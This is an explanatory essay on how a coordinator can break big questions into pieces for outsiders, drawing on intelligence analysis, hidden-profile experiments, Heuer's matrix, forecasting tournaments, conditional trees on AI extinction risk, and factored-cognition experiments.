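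A puzzle has an answer, even if the people asking don't know it. Treverton's examples are how many missiles the Soviet Union had and how far they could travel. A mystery has no answer yet, because it depends on future interactions among many factors, including choices that people haven't made. More facts can solve a puzzle, but with a mystery an analyst can at best identify the most important factors and judge how they might interact, based on how they have interacted before.

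A rival's chip output last year is a puzzle, as is past smuggling. Factory managers know the output, and Epoch AI has estimated Huawei's production without their figures.

It is a mystery how the rival would react if the leading country offered a treaty limiting the training of powerful AI systems. The rival's leaders may never have discussed such an offer, so even a spy who could read all their files might find nothing useful. Their reaction would depend on the terms, on who is in power when the offer arrives, and on what the leading country does with its own laboratories in the meantime.

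A coordinator can still hand out parts of a mystery. A historian can describe how the rival behaved in earlier arms control talks, and an engineer can say whether inspectors could verify a limit on training. But no outsider can look up how the rival will react, and a coordinator who asks for that in the same format as the chip count will probably get a number that looks just as reliable. If the rival's leaders secretly decide to refuse any treaty, the mystery becomes a puzzle that a spy could solve, for as long as they hold to that decision.

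Collecting more facts about a mystery can even do harm, by making people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, describes an experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic. Eight experienced horse-race handicappers predicted the results of past races, using first five pieces of information of their choice about the horses, then ten, twenty and forty. Their accuracy stayed about the same, but their confidence kept rising.

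### Pieces that stay apart

In April 1970 CIA analysts drafted a long memorandum on the war in Indochina. They judged that even a heavy American and South Vietnamese attack on enemy bases in Cambodia probably wouldn't stop the North Vietnamese from fighting. The analysts didn't know that the White House was about to order such an attack. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, knew but had agreed not to tell them. He received the draft 13 days before the attack and decided the day before it began not to send the memorandum to the White House.

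Helms's assistant George Carver told the Senate committee that Helms thought the paper might look "a little fatuous", because its writers had assumed that no big change was coming. A member of the board that oversaw such papers gave a less flattering explanation, that Helms thought sending the White House such bad news would be counterproductive. Helms couldn't remember. The two explanations are hard to separate, which is a danger of withholding information from outsiders, as managers also did with some technicians at wartime Los Alamos. If the outsiders' answer is unwelcome, the coordinator can always say that they didn't have the full picture.

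The attacks of September 11, 2001 are the best-known case of related pieces of intelligence never being put together. According to *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), the CIA tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting in Malaysia in January 2000 and learned that he had an American visa. By March it knew that one of his companions, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put either man on a watchlist until late August 2001, and less than three weeks later both were on the plane that hit the Pentagon.

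The FBI also had fragments. In July 2001 an agent in Phoenix wrote a memo suggesting that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August, agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had little flying experience and wanted to learn to handle a jumbo jet. The commission thought the memo might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously, though it didn't believe that acting on the memo would have uncovered the plot. An answer can be useful in this way only when it is combined with another.

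The commission partly blamed a rule that people must show a "need to know" before they can see information. The rule works only if somebody can tell in advance who will need which information. A coordinator who splits a question makes the same assumption when deciding which outsider gets which facts.

The commission admitted that it couldn't say whether any single step would have stopped the hijackers, and the fragments are much easier to pick out now than they were among thousands of other reports. Sharing also has risks. In 2010 an Army analyst copied a huge number of diplomatic cables from a widely shared network and gave them to WikiLeaks, and the State Department then temporarily cut its cable database off from that network.

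The pieces might not have come together even if the people holding them had met. Garold Stasser and William Titus tested a similar situation in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each, so anyone who read everything had good reason to choose A.

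In some groups everyone read everything. In others Stasser and Titus divided the information so that each member saw only two of candidate A's good points, and a different two from everyone else. In one version each member also saw all four of candidate B's good points, so B looked better to each person, though the group as a whole had all of A's good points. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

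When every member had all the facts, 83% of groups chose A. When the facts were divided among members, fewer than a quarter did, even though they could talk for as long as they needed and share what they had read. Members mostly discussed what they all already knew. A fact is more likely to come up when four people have read it than when only one has. People also tend to bring up facts that support their initial choice.

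Later experiments have repeated the result many times. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups in which everyone had all the information. They also mentioned far more shared than unshared information, a gap of about two standard deviations, which is very large for this kind of research. Groups that brought out more of their unshared facts made better decisions. Talking through a computer instead of face to face made no difference.

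These experiments deal out the facts so as to mislead each member. Real information probably isn't often divided this way, so the eightfold figure is likely to overstate the everyday loss. But the result is still useful to a coordinator whose outsiders never meet. Before any discussion, most of the students with divided facts already preferred the wrong candidate. A coordinator who counted their votes would have chosen B, whereas one who asked each student for their list of facts could have found that A was better. Outsiders should therefore report what they found as well as what they concluded from it. Experimenters have tried passing along written findings in this way with crowd workers on mock intelligence cases.

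### Heuer's matrix

Heuer's book has the best-known advice on how to put the findings together. Heuer advised analysts to break a problem into parts and write them down. People can keep only about seven things in mind at once, so an analyst who weighs a dozen considerations mentally will tend to forget some or swing between them. Heuer liked Benjamin Franklin's method of listing the reasons for and against a choice in two columns and crossing out reasons of equal weight on opposite sides. Writing the parts down also lets colleagues see where they disagree.

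Heuer's method for this is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a page and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them doesn't help the analyst choose. In Heuer's example, a doctor can tell from a high temperature that the patient is ill, but not which illness it is. The analyst then looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it. This is meant to stop people from settling on a favourite early and collecting support for it.

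China's decision to restrict imports of the H20 chip, for example, is equally consistent with Beijing being confident in its own chips and with Beijing distrusting American ones. An analyst using the matrix would therefore give the decision little weight in choosing between the two explanations, however dramatic it was. However, if two reports against an explanation come from the same source, they fill two rows of the matrix, and an analyst who simply counts the marks will count one objection twice.

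Analysis of Competing Hypotheses spread widely through Western intelligence services because its logic was appealing, well before anyone had tested it much. Dhami, Belton and Mandel, in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019), randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or to work as they liked. The analysts trained in the method didn't follow all of its steps. The study found mixed evidence that it reduced bias towards a favoured explanation, and some signs that it made judgments less consistent and less accurate. In experiments described in *Cognitive Bias in Intelligence Analysis* (2020), Martha Whitesmith found no significant reduction in that bias, or in the tendency to give information undue weight because of when it arrived.

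These are small studies of short exercises, and a method that does little for one person in an afternoon might still help a team keep track of a case over months. But its supporters now have to show that it does.

In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami asked analysts to judge which of four fictional tribes a person belonged to, given the size of each tribe and how common certain traits were in it. The correct probabilities could be calculated exactly, so the researchers could measure the analysts' accuracy. Analysts who used Heuer's method were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of analysts who didn't use it.

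Adjusting and averaging the analysts' estimates afterward did help. Many analysts had given the four tribes probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's probabilities to total 100%, then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61%.

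## How do forecasting tournaments turn a big question into ones that can be scored?

Mandel and colleagues could measure their analysts' errors because they had invented the tribes and so knew the right probabilities. Nobody knows the right probability that smuggling into China will stay low. But forecasting tournaments ask many people to put probabilities on many events, and as some events happen and others don't, it gradually becomes clear whose probabilities to trust.

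From 2010 to 2014, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a tournament to forecast geopolitical events between one month and one year away. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, won every year. It recruited thousands of volunteers, trained them and combined their forecasts.

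Organisers can only score a question if it is resolvable, meaning it has a date and criteria that let anyone check the outcome. "Will relations between the United States and China get worse?" has no date or criteria. Organisers could score "Will the two countries trade more than $600 billion of goods in 2021, by the Census Bureau's count?", but that isn't what a policymaker wants to know. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) wrote in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* that "the specificity required to make questions rigorously resolvable precludes asking 'big' questions."

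In the policy memo *Collaborative Intelligence*, the Federation of American Scientists criticizes IARPA for favoring questions that were easy to write and check over ones that were more relevant to policy. That choice made sense for an experiment on accuracy, which needs many questions that resolve quickly. For the next round, the federation wants the officials who will use the forecasts to help write the questions.

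Tetlock's remedy was to ask clusters of short-term, resolvable questions whose answers together shift the odds in a larger debate. Slides of his posted by the investment bank Nomura show a cluster on whether AI is driving a fourth industrial revolution. It includes questions about the automation of half of all accounting jobs by 2020, driverless Uber cars in Las Vegas in 2017, and the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo won, and most accountants kept their jobs. Someone who had forecast both results correctly would still have had to decide which was stronger evidence about an industrial revolution.

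### Four signs of tension

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, built a simplified version of Tetlock's idea in 2020 and called it Foretell. By October, about 1,000 people had registered as forecasters, most of them graduate students in relevant fields. *Future Indices* (Page, Aiken and Murdick, 2020) describes the method in five steps.

They began by building scenarios for 2025 from two uncertainties: whether tension between the United States and China would rise or fall, and whether the American AI industry would boom or decline. Rising tension with a boom gave "Tense Economic-Security Balance", falling tension with a boom gave "Virtually Integrated", and rising tension with a decline gave "Domestic & Securitized". They left out falling tension with a decline because, after talking to experts, they judged it unlikely. That was probably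 reasonable, but a coordinator who drops a scenario at the start won't collect evidence for it later. They then listed each scenario's predictors, the near-term trends that would lead up to it, such as more Pentagon spending on AI research.

Second, Page and colleagues chose four proxies, since nobody can look up the level of tension between two countries. These were trade in goods, the share of O visas (for people with extraordinary abilities) that goes to Chinese nationals, the share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. Third, they gathered past figures for each proxy and asked the crowd to forecast the next ones.

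The fourth step was to compare the crowd's forecast with a projection that a standard algorithm made from past figures alone. Page and colleagues call the gap "trend departure". They care more about the gap than the level because a surprise should make a policymaker reconsider. For example, trade with China was $560 billion in 2019, which was $109 billion below the projection.

The last step was to put the gaps on a common scale and combine them:

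trend departure = (forecast − projection) ÷ width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

A gap of $109 billion is more surprising in a steady series than in an erratic one, so the departure is the gap divided by the width of the interval. In 2019 the interval was $71 billion wide, which made the departure 1.5. For 2021 the crowd forecast trade of $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. This gap was larger, but the departure was only 0.9 because the unusual result in 2019 had widened the interval to $156 billion. All four proxies are below, with signs set so that a positive number means more tension.

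| Proxy | Trend departure | Equal weights | Weights favouring trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less trade | 0.9 | 25% | 50% |
| Fewer O visas | 1.1 | 25% | 20% |
| More unfavourable views of China | 0.5 | 25% | 20% |
| More airspace incursions | 0 | 25% | 10% |
| **Tension score** | | **0.6** | **0.8** |

Page and colleagues used 0.6 and noted that someone who thinks trade matters most would get 0.8. From the overall pattern of the predictors, they concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were in a close race. They didn't add the predictors up into a score for each scenario because they thought that, with so few metrics, this would magnify the errors in choosing and weighting them.

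Page and colleagues were right to be wary of the arithmetic. Their table has five predictors, with scores of 0.6 for tension, 0.2 for Pentagon AI research, 0.2 for commercial AI research, −0.3 for skilled migration and 5.2 for remote work in technology. If one adds each score to a scenario that the trend fits and subtracts it from a scenario that the trend contradicts, Virtually Integrated gets 4.3, Tense Economic-Security Balance gets 1.0 and Domestic & Securitized gets −4.3. Virtually Integrated wins easily, even though they thought the evidence pointed away from it. Nearly all of its lead comes from one proxy, the share of software engineering jobs that allow remote work, which had shot up in the pandemic.

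Counting only the direction of each trend gives a different result. Tense Economic-Security Balance fits all three of the predictors that apply to it, Domestic & Securitized fits three of five, and Virtually Integrated fits two of five. So which scenario was ahead depended partly on how the forecasts were combined, and Foretell didn't have a rule for this last stage.

### How the trade forecast turned out

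The two countries traded $657.4 billion of goods in 2021, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Top Trading Partners*. The crowd's forecast of $505 billion was about $152 billion too low, while the projection of $647 billion was about $10 billion too low. Trade was slightly above its trend, whereas the crowd had expected it to fall steeply below.

Replacing the trade forecast with the true figure, and leaving the other three forecasts unchanged, lowers the tension score from 0.6 to 0.4 with equal weights and from 0.8 to 0.3 with the weights that favour trade. The weights that favour trade looked like the better-informed choice, but they would have produced a larger error.

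The recovery in trade doesn't show that tension was lower than people thought. The share of Americans with an unfavourable view of China rose further above its trend than the crowd had forecast, and trade can recover for reasons unrelated to diplomacy, such as households buying more goods during a pandemic. The two proxies gave conflicting evidence about tension, and we can't tell from the numbers which one was tracking it.

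One miss is also weak evidence about the crowd's general skill. In March 2021, CSET analysed the 16 questions of this type that had resolved by then. The crowd's average error was 0.28 trend departures, and the projection's was 0.54. The crowd was clearly closer on nine questions and the projection on two, and CSET counted the other five as ties.

The 2020 trade question shows how the scoring worked. The projection was $635 billion, the crowd forecast $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. Measured in widths of the $151 billion interval, the crowd's forecast was 0.8 below the projection and the actual figure was 0.5 below it, so the crowd's error was 0.3 and the projection's was 0.5. The crowd was right that trade would fall short of its trend, but it exaggerated the shortfall, and by much more the next year.

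This is decent evidence that people add something to a projection, but it is weaker than the averages suggest. Much of the crowd's lead comes from three big surprises: remote software jobs, visas for Chinese nationals, and news articles about privacy and security. Without those three, the average errors in CSET's table are about 0.25 for the crowd and 0.35 for the projection. All 16 questions came due during the pandemic, when past data were an unusually poor guide. CSET also warns that some forecasters could have seen early figures for the period they were forecasting. It used earlier forecasts to recheck the questions where that seemed most likely and found no meaningful difference.

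The crowd's mistakes can also share a cause. The crowd expected funding for facial recognition companies and media criticism of the technology to stay on trend, but both dropped. Averaging several proxies cancels errors only when the errors are unrelated, and a crowd that is too pessimistic about China will probably be too pessimistic about several signs of tension.

### Disagreeing about the facts or about what they mean

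CSET's staff chose Foretell's scenarios and proxies themselves, but policymakers who think about the problem differently have little use for the resulting forecasts. Page (2021), in *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, therefore let people with a stake in the question help choose its parts. The big question was how the relationship between the US Defense Department and Silicon Valley would develop.

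Page interviewed 17 people with professional ties to the department, industry or academia. He asked them to imagine that in five years the relationship had turned out better or worse than they expected, and to give the most likely reasons. From their answers he drew up two measures of the relationship, contracts and the department's access to technical talent, and six factors that might affect it, such as Chinese military aggression and protests by technology workers. He then found 19 metrics for these measures and factors. The 17 people and a crowd of 382 forecasters on Foretell forecast all 19.

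Ten of the 17 expected the relationship to improve, five expected it to stay the same and two expected it to get worse. Page looked for metrics on which the ten optimists' forecasts differed from those of the other seven. The clearest differences were on three: how many Americans would have low confidence in the military, how much revenue the biggest technology companies would earn, and how much those companies would earn from defence contracts. On all three, the crowd's forecasts were closer to those of the seven. With 19 metrics and only 17 people, one such difference could easily be luck, but the result is still useful to an optimist.

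The interviewees mostly agreed on how each factor would affect the relationship. For example, 82% thought more Chinese military aggression would improve it. The exception was the strength of the American technology sector. Nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger sector would help, and none of the others did. A crowd forecast can't settle that disagreement, because the two sides would draw different conclusions even if they accepted the same revenue forecast.

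People can also draw opposite conclusions about the chip controls from the same production figures. Before paying for a forecast of Huawei's output, a coordinator should find out whether the advisers disagree about that output.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

Foretell's staff decided which small questions bore on the big one and left the strength of the connection vague. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, instead asked experts to name the events that would change their minds, then measured how much each event would do so (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Conditional Trees*, 2024).

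A conditional tree is a diagram that leads from nearer events to a distant outcome, with a probability on each branch. McCaslin and colleagues chose human extinction caused by AI by 2100 as their outcome, and defined it as a world population below 5,000 with AI as the proximate cause. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or its risks and three "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) for about an hour each.

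Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction. The interviewer then asked for events that were at least 10% likely to happen by about 2030 and would raise this probability a lot. The interviewee picked the best one, gave a new probability assuming it had happened, and repeated the exercise for later dates such as 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose ideas led to one of the most valuable questions could win $1,000. The institute's staff turned the ideas into 75 resolvable questions.

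Eight superforecasters then rated the 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The staff chose a much smaller set based partly on these ratings, and the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question in that set. They also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where anyone can make forecasts.

### What an answer is worth

The rating is called the value of information. It measures how much a person expects the answer to a small question to change their belief about the big one. Call the event in the small question c and the big outcome U. The forecaster gives the probability of c, the probability of U, and the probability of U if c happens. Those three numbers fix the probability of U if c doesn't happen. The formula is

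VOI = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability p is from an old probability q:

D(p, q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The result is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2. D is zero when the probability doesn't change, and it grows as the change gets larger. The formula weights each possible change by how likely it is.

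Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 0.2 chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, they will put the risk of catastrophe at 0.17, and if it doesn't, at 0.02. Their estimate of the risk today must then be 0.2 × 0.17 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.05. The divergence is about 0.138 bits for the move from 0.05 to 0.17, and about 0.018 bits for the move from 0.05 to 0.02. The value of information is the average of these divergences, weighted by the chance of each outcome: 0.2 × 0.138 + 0.8 × 0.018, or about 0.042 bits.

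That number means little without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was to begin with. Somebody who puts a risk at 0.05 has about 0.286 bits of uncertainty, and only a direct answer to the big question could remove all of it. The event would remove about 15%. McCaslin and colleagues report this percentage because otherwise a person who is nearly certain that AI won't cause extinction would seem to find every question worthless.

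Forecasters find these numbers hard to give, and many of the eight at first gave answers that couldn't all be true. For example, someone might put the chance of the catastrophe at 0.01, the chance of the event at 0.5, and the chance of the catastrophe given the event at 0.04. The chance of both would then be 0.02, which is more than the chance of the catastrophe itself. The survey flagged such answers and prompted people to revise them.

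A question with a high value of information may also have no effect on a decision. Suppose a coordinator gives the chip controls a 0.8 chance of success and will keep them at anything above 0.5. Question X is equally likely to move the estimate to 0.95 or to 0.65. Question Y has a 90% chance of moving it to 0.84 and a 10% chance of moving it to 0.44. X is worth about 0.11 bits and Y about 0.05, but only Y could lead the coordinator to drop the controls. Someone choosing questions for a pending decision should check which answers would move the estimate across the threshold before ranking the questions by bits.

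### Nine times as informative, to eight people

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The p-value was .025, meaning a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in 40 if there were no real difference. For questions resolving later, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the p-value was .10, so chance is a more plausible explanation. Nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than all ten of the popular ones.

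The interview questions could be expected to score higher than the popular ones. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that forecasting websites don't try to find questions that bear on human extinction, and that people are drawn to questions that are interesting in themselves. Two of the popular questions, on AI films and on chess, scored zero when rounded to two decimal places. The staff had also already filtered the interview questions, partly using quick ratings from the same eight people. So the comparison is between some of the best of 75 purpose-written questions and ten chosen for their popularity.

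With eight raters, one person's answer can also change the results a lot. The highest-scoring question for 2030, about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, averaged 3.55% of the maximum score. One forecaster thought this had only a 0.5% chance of happening but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which gives a score of 25% of the maximum. The other seven scores must have averaged about 0.5% of the maximum, which would have put the question in the middle of the list. Going by the averages in the report, leaving out that one answer reduces the overall advantage for 2030 by about a third, though the advantage remains large.

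The same forecaster had rated the same question at 1.8% two months earlier, in the quick round. Everyone in the quick round gave zero to another question, about whether revenue from deep learning would keep doubling every two years, but it ranked second in the slow round. Across all the 2030 questions, the quick and slow ratings had almost no correlation (0.03). For the later dates the correlation was 0.99, but a few large values may account for that.

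The ninefold figure also describes only the superforecasters, whose average estimate of the risk was 0.25%. McCaslin and colleagues separately surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI and whose average estimate was 17%. Each expert rated only a few questions. Two of those questions were popular ones from the websites, and one of them did badly. The other, about whether a machine would match graduate students on a broad exam before 2040, ranked third of 13 for the experts, with a score of 4.19% of the maximum. Its score for the superforecasters was 0.14%. If a coordinator asks one group to choose the questions, another group may therefore learn nothing from the answers.

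The ratings record how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody yet knows whether those expectations are right. From 2030 the institute can ask the same people again and see whether they did change their minds. The big question can't be used to check the ratings for a long time, because it resolves only in 2100 or once almost everyone has died.

The method is also labor-intensive. It required more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers, and experts who were happy to talk for an hour were much less willing to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview, and perhaps using language models for some of the work. Researchers have since tested how well AI systems write forecasting questions.

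### What the wording loses

Between the interview and the rating, the institute's writers turned experts' ideas into resolvable questions, a step the institute calls operationalization. They considered several versions of each idea, listed cases in which a version would resolve the wrong way, and sometimes loosened conditions so that the event wasn't too unlikely to be worth asking about. Despite this care, the original ideas changed a good deal.

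The question about AI systems shutting people out is an example. The expert had described many people losing control over their lives in some important administrative matter, with significant harm and an inadequate response. The finished question counts as a "yes" if any one of five precise tests is met, such as AI systems keeping at least 1% of a country's people from their money for a year. None of the tests covers the response, so a country that dealt firmly with the problem once it came to light would still count as a "yes", although the inadequate response may have been what worried the expert most.

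Other ideas gained conditions that weren't in the original. One expert suggested that countries might build AI into their procedures for launching nuclear weapons. The finished question can resolve "yes" in three ways. One is that AI becomes a main worry among mainstream nuclear experts while the US government spends at least 0.1% of GDP on it. That could happen without any country building AI into its launch procedures. Another expert proposed "no progress on AI discourse/regulation by 2030". The resulting question depends on the growth of private investment and an international opinion poll, and doesn't mention regulation.

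Sometimes the question writers replaced a fact with a person's opinion of it. For example, an expert wanted to know whether anyone would develop AI that plans and understands its strategic situation, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it. The finished question is whether Carlsmith will say by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists. This is sensible because Carlsmith is well placed to judge and anyone can check what he said, but forecasters also have to consider how cautious he is.

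The most instructive case is a question dated 2026. The expert's idea was that AI systems would be helping to develop AI systems, which they plainly are. But the finished question requires two of three other things: review articles written entirely by AI in reasonably good journals, commercial apps written entirely by AI, and a survey in which most leading mechanical engineers say they couldn't do their research without AI. Someone who saw only the resolution might learn little about whether AI was speeding up its own development.

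Rewording a question can also change its ratings. One forecaster rated a question on engineered pathogens at 43% of the maximum in the quick round, when it was only partly drafted, and at 1.2% once it was complete. McCaslin and colleagues think the new wording may explain the drop.

Outsiders see only the finished question, so they can't tell what was lost in drafting it. The interviewer, who had heard the expert explain the idea, had the final say on the wording. The staff could also send the finished text back to the expert for comments. For the chip question, a coordinator could ask the adviser who suggested a subquestion to read the final version and describe a case in which it would resolve the wrong way.

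### Questions that only work together

Ten of the experts' 25 questions on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) combined it with another theme, such as political attention or spending on computing power. Eight of those ten required both conditions to hold. One of the eight was about a future with high spending on AI, agreement among experts that alignment is very difficult, and too little political attention. The concerned experts thought this future would multiply the risk by 4.2 on average, the largest increase for any question they rated.

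Most questions on forecasting websites cover one theme at a time, and separate answers can't show how informative a combination is. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of war at 0.09 if exactly one of two rivals has a powerful new AI system, and at 0.01 if both or neither do. Each rival independently has a 0.5 chance of getting it. Learning whether one rival has the system leaves the risk at 0.05, because the other is as likely to have it as not. Each question therefore has zero value of information on its own, and a coordinator who ranks questions one by one will discard both. Learning both answers would reduce the forecaster's uncertainty by an average of about 0.028 bits, or roughly a tenth.

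The two events here are independent, but their effects on the risk can't be separated. This problem differs from the dependence between answers that undermined the two panels' estimates of 0.6.

McCaslin and colleagues took the four questions that superforecasters had found most informative and asked the forecasters about all 16 combinations of "yes" and "no" answers. The seven who replied had to give each combination a probability, make the probabilities add up to 100%, and estimate the risk of extinction under each. If all four events happened, the group's estimate of extinction risk would be 10.7 times as high as before. If none did, it would be 0.3 times as high.

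The separate ratings had given a larger increase, 23-fold, for just one event, a disaster in which AI unintentionally kills more than a million people and the world responds ineffectively. That figure was an average of each person's own multiplier, so one huge multiplier could dominate it. For the combinations, the researchers averaged the probabilities before calculating the increase. Two of the seven had also raised their estimates of the risk in the meantime, each by about a factor of four. The events of those months or the exercise itself may have changed their minds.

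As with the possible packages of chip controls, there are soon too many combinations to ask about. A coordinator has to guess which few questions belong together, and the experts who suggested combining them are the most likely to guess well.

### Why the worried and the sceptical stay apart

McCaslin and colleagues also calculated a "value of discrimination", which is how much two people expect an answer to reduce their disagreement. It can be negative if the answer would increase their disagreement. A question can be very informative to both people without bringing them closer, for example if each would double their estimate of the risk.

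The institute had already tried to find such questions by bringing the two sides together in an adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes how 22 people spent weeks looking for the events before 2030 that would most change their minds. The concerned side put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither side moved much. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to narrow that gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

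The eight superforecasters who rated the conditional trees had all taken part. They had already heard the other side's arguments at length, so their low estimates probably don't come from being unfamiliar with the case for concern.

In both projects the sceptics mostly wanted to know whether AI had caused concrete harm, while the concerned side cared more about how capable AI systems were and whether anyone had aligned them. McCaslin and colleagues think this may be because the sceptics expect alignment to be an ordinary technical problem that people will solve when they need to. If so, learning that researchers haven't solved it yet would not alarm them.

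The clearest example is the question of whether there will still be no aligned artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, roughly human abilities) by 2070. For the concerned experts, it was the most informative of all the questions, at 15% of the maximum, and a "yes" would raise their estimate of the risk by about half on average. For the superforecasters, it reached 0.4% of the maximum, and a "yes" would lower their estimate by about a fifth. They may have reasoned that if there is no aligned general AI in 2070, there is probably no general AI at all.

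## Can people who each see one piece solve the whole?

The superforecasters who rated questions about AI and extinction knew what the questions were for, and any of them could have tried to think through the whole subject alone. Many outsiders can't, because they may have only ten minutes or one paragraph of evidence, and no idea what the other outsiders are doing. Researchers have run several experiments under roughly those conditions, using puzzles, film reviews and invented crimes because those have known answers. Some were testing factored cognition, the idea that people or AI systems can solve hard problems through many small, self-contained pieces of thinking.

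### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, a small team interested in AI safety ran an experiment called Relay and published the results in 2020. Players worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of math problems that people solve by writing short programs. One of the simpler puzzles asks how many ways there are to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player read the puzzle, made notes in a shared document and wrote some code. After ten minutes, a second player who had never seen the puzzle took over the notes and code. The handoffs continued until a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

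The organisers thought that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, and expected Relay to be much slower. The 103 programmers who volunteered began 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. If the organisers' estimate is right, people working alone could have solved at least 32 in that time.

That comparison is rough, because nobody asked the same programmers to solve the same puzzles alone. Only 25 of the 40 chains had more than five players, and the average puzzle received 72 minutes of work, so many chains probably stopped too early. The players also had little practice at handing work to strangers. One of the organisers later wrote that it was unclear whether the choice of puzzles, the teams or the software was to blame.

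Some chains did well. Players solved one puzzle in three turns, each quickly building on the last. On another, 13 attempts produced an answer off by only a hundred-millionth, which still counts as unsolved.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on a puzzle about numbers that contain all ten digits. Their program recorded which digits each number had used so far, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The players made a lot of progress on the rest of the program, but the mistake was still there when the last player finished. Finding it required understanding both the puzzle and a long program that other people had written, and each player's ten minutes wasn't enough for that.

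One participant said that the notes sometimes ran to ten pages, which listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step, and that reading them took the whole turn. The participant made the most progress when somebody had left a specific job to do. For example, one puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which the participant could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle.

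A prime test is a self-contained subquestion in the strict sense, but somebody earlier in the chain had to understand the puzzle well enough to see that it needed one, and nobody in Relay had that job. Players partly made up for this by inventing ways to organise the notes, such as crossing out dead ends and labelling parts others could skip. Some used their turns to tidy up and list next steps. However, the participant warned that it wasn't always possible to find self-contained jobs, and gave tracking down a bug as an example.

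### One step of an argument

Ought, a research nonprofit that worked on factored cognition, also began by asking people to divide problems themselves. In 2019 it mostly switched to an easier arrangement, in which experts who have seen everything break up an argument and outsiders check the pieces.

In a test it published in January 2020, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built a claim tree, with the claim at the top, a few subclaims that supported it, and short quotations from the review that supported each subclaim. The expert made the best case for the claim even when it was false. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

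Judges who hadn't read the review each looked at one step. Some saw a subclaim and its quotations and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were true. At least four judges rated each step.

Ought counted a claim as true only if the judges found every step in its tree likely to be valid. Unlike many coordinators, it set this rule for combining the answers before they came in, except for two numbers discussed below.

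Ought tested each claim at three depths. At depth 0 the judges saw only the claim. At depth 1 they also saw quotations, and at depth 2 they saw subclaims too. The experts made 51 trees, but only 49 had enough judgments at depth 2, so the last row covers slightly fewer claims.

| Depth | What the tree contains | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 0.55 |
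| 1 | Claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.65 |
| 2 | Claim, subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.69 |

Someone who rejected every claim without reading anything would have been right about 51% of the time, so 69% accuracy is a modest improvement. The difference in accuracy between depth 1 and depth 2 comes from one or two claims, and Ought says its results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly.

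Even these figures are optimistic, because Ought chose two settings after seeing the data: which judge's rating to use when the judges disagreed, and the pass mark for a step. At depth 2 the best settings were roughly the lowest rating that any judge gave and a pass mark of 23%, so a single very sceptical judge could cause a claim to be rejected. With the rating a quarter of the way up from the lowest and a pass mark of 50%, accuracy fell to 0.59. With the middle rating and a pass mark of 75%, it fell to 0.55. The results are this sensitive to the settings because judges who saw the same step often disagreed widely about it.

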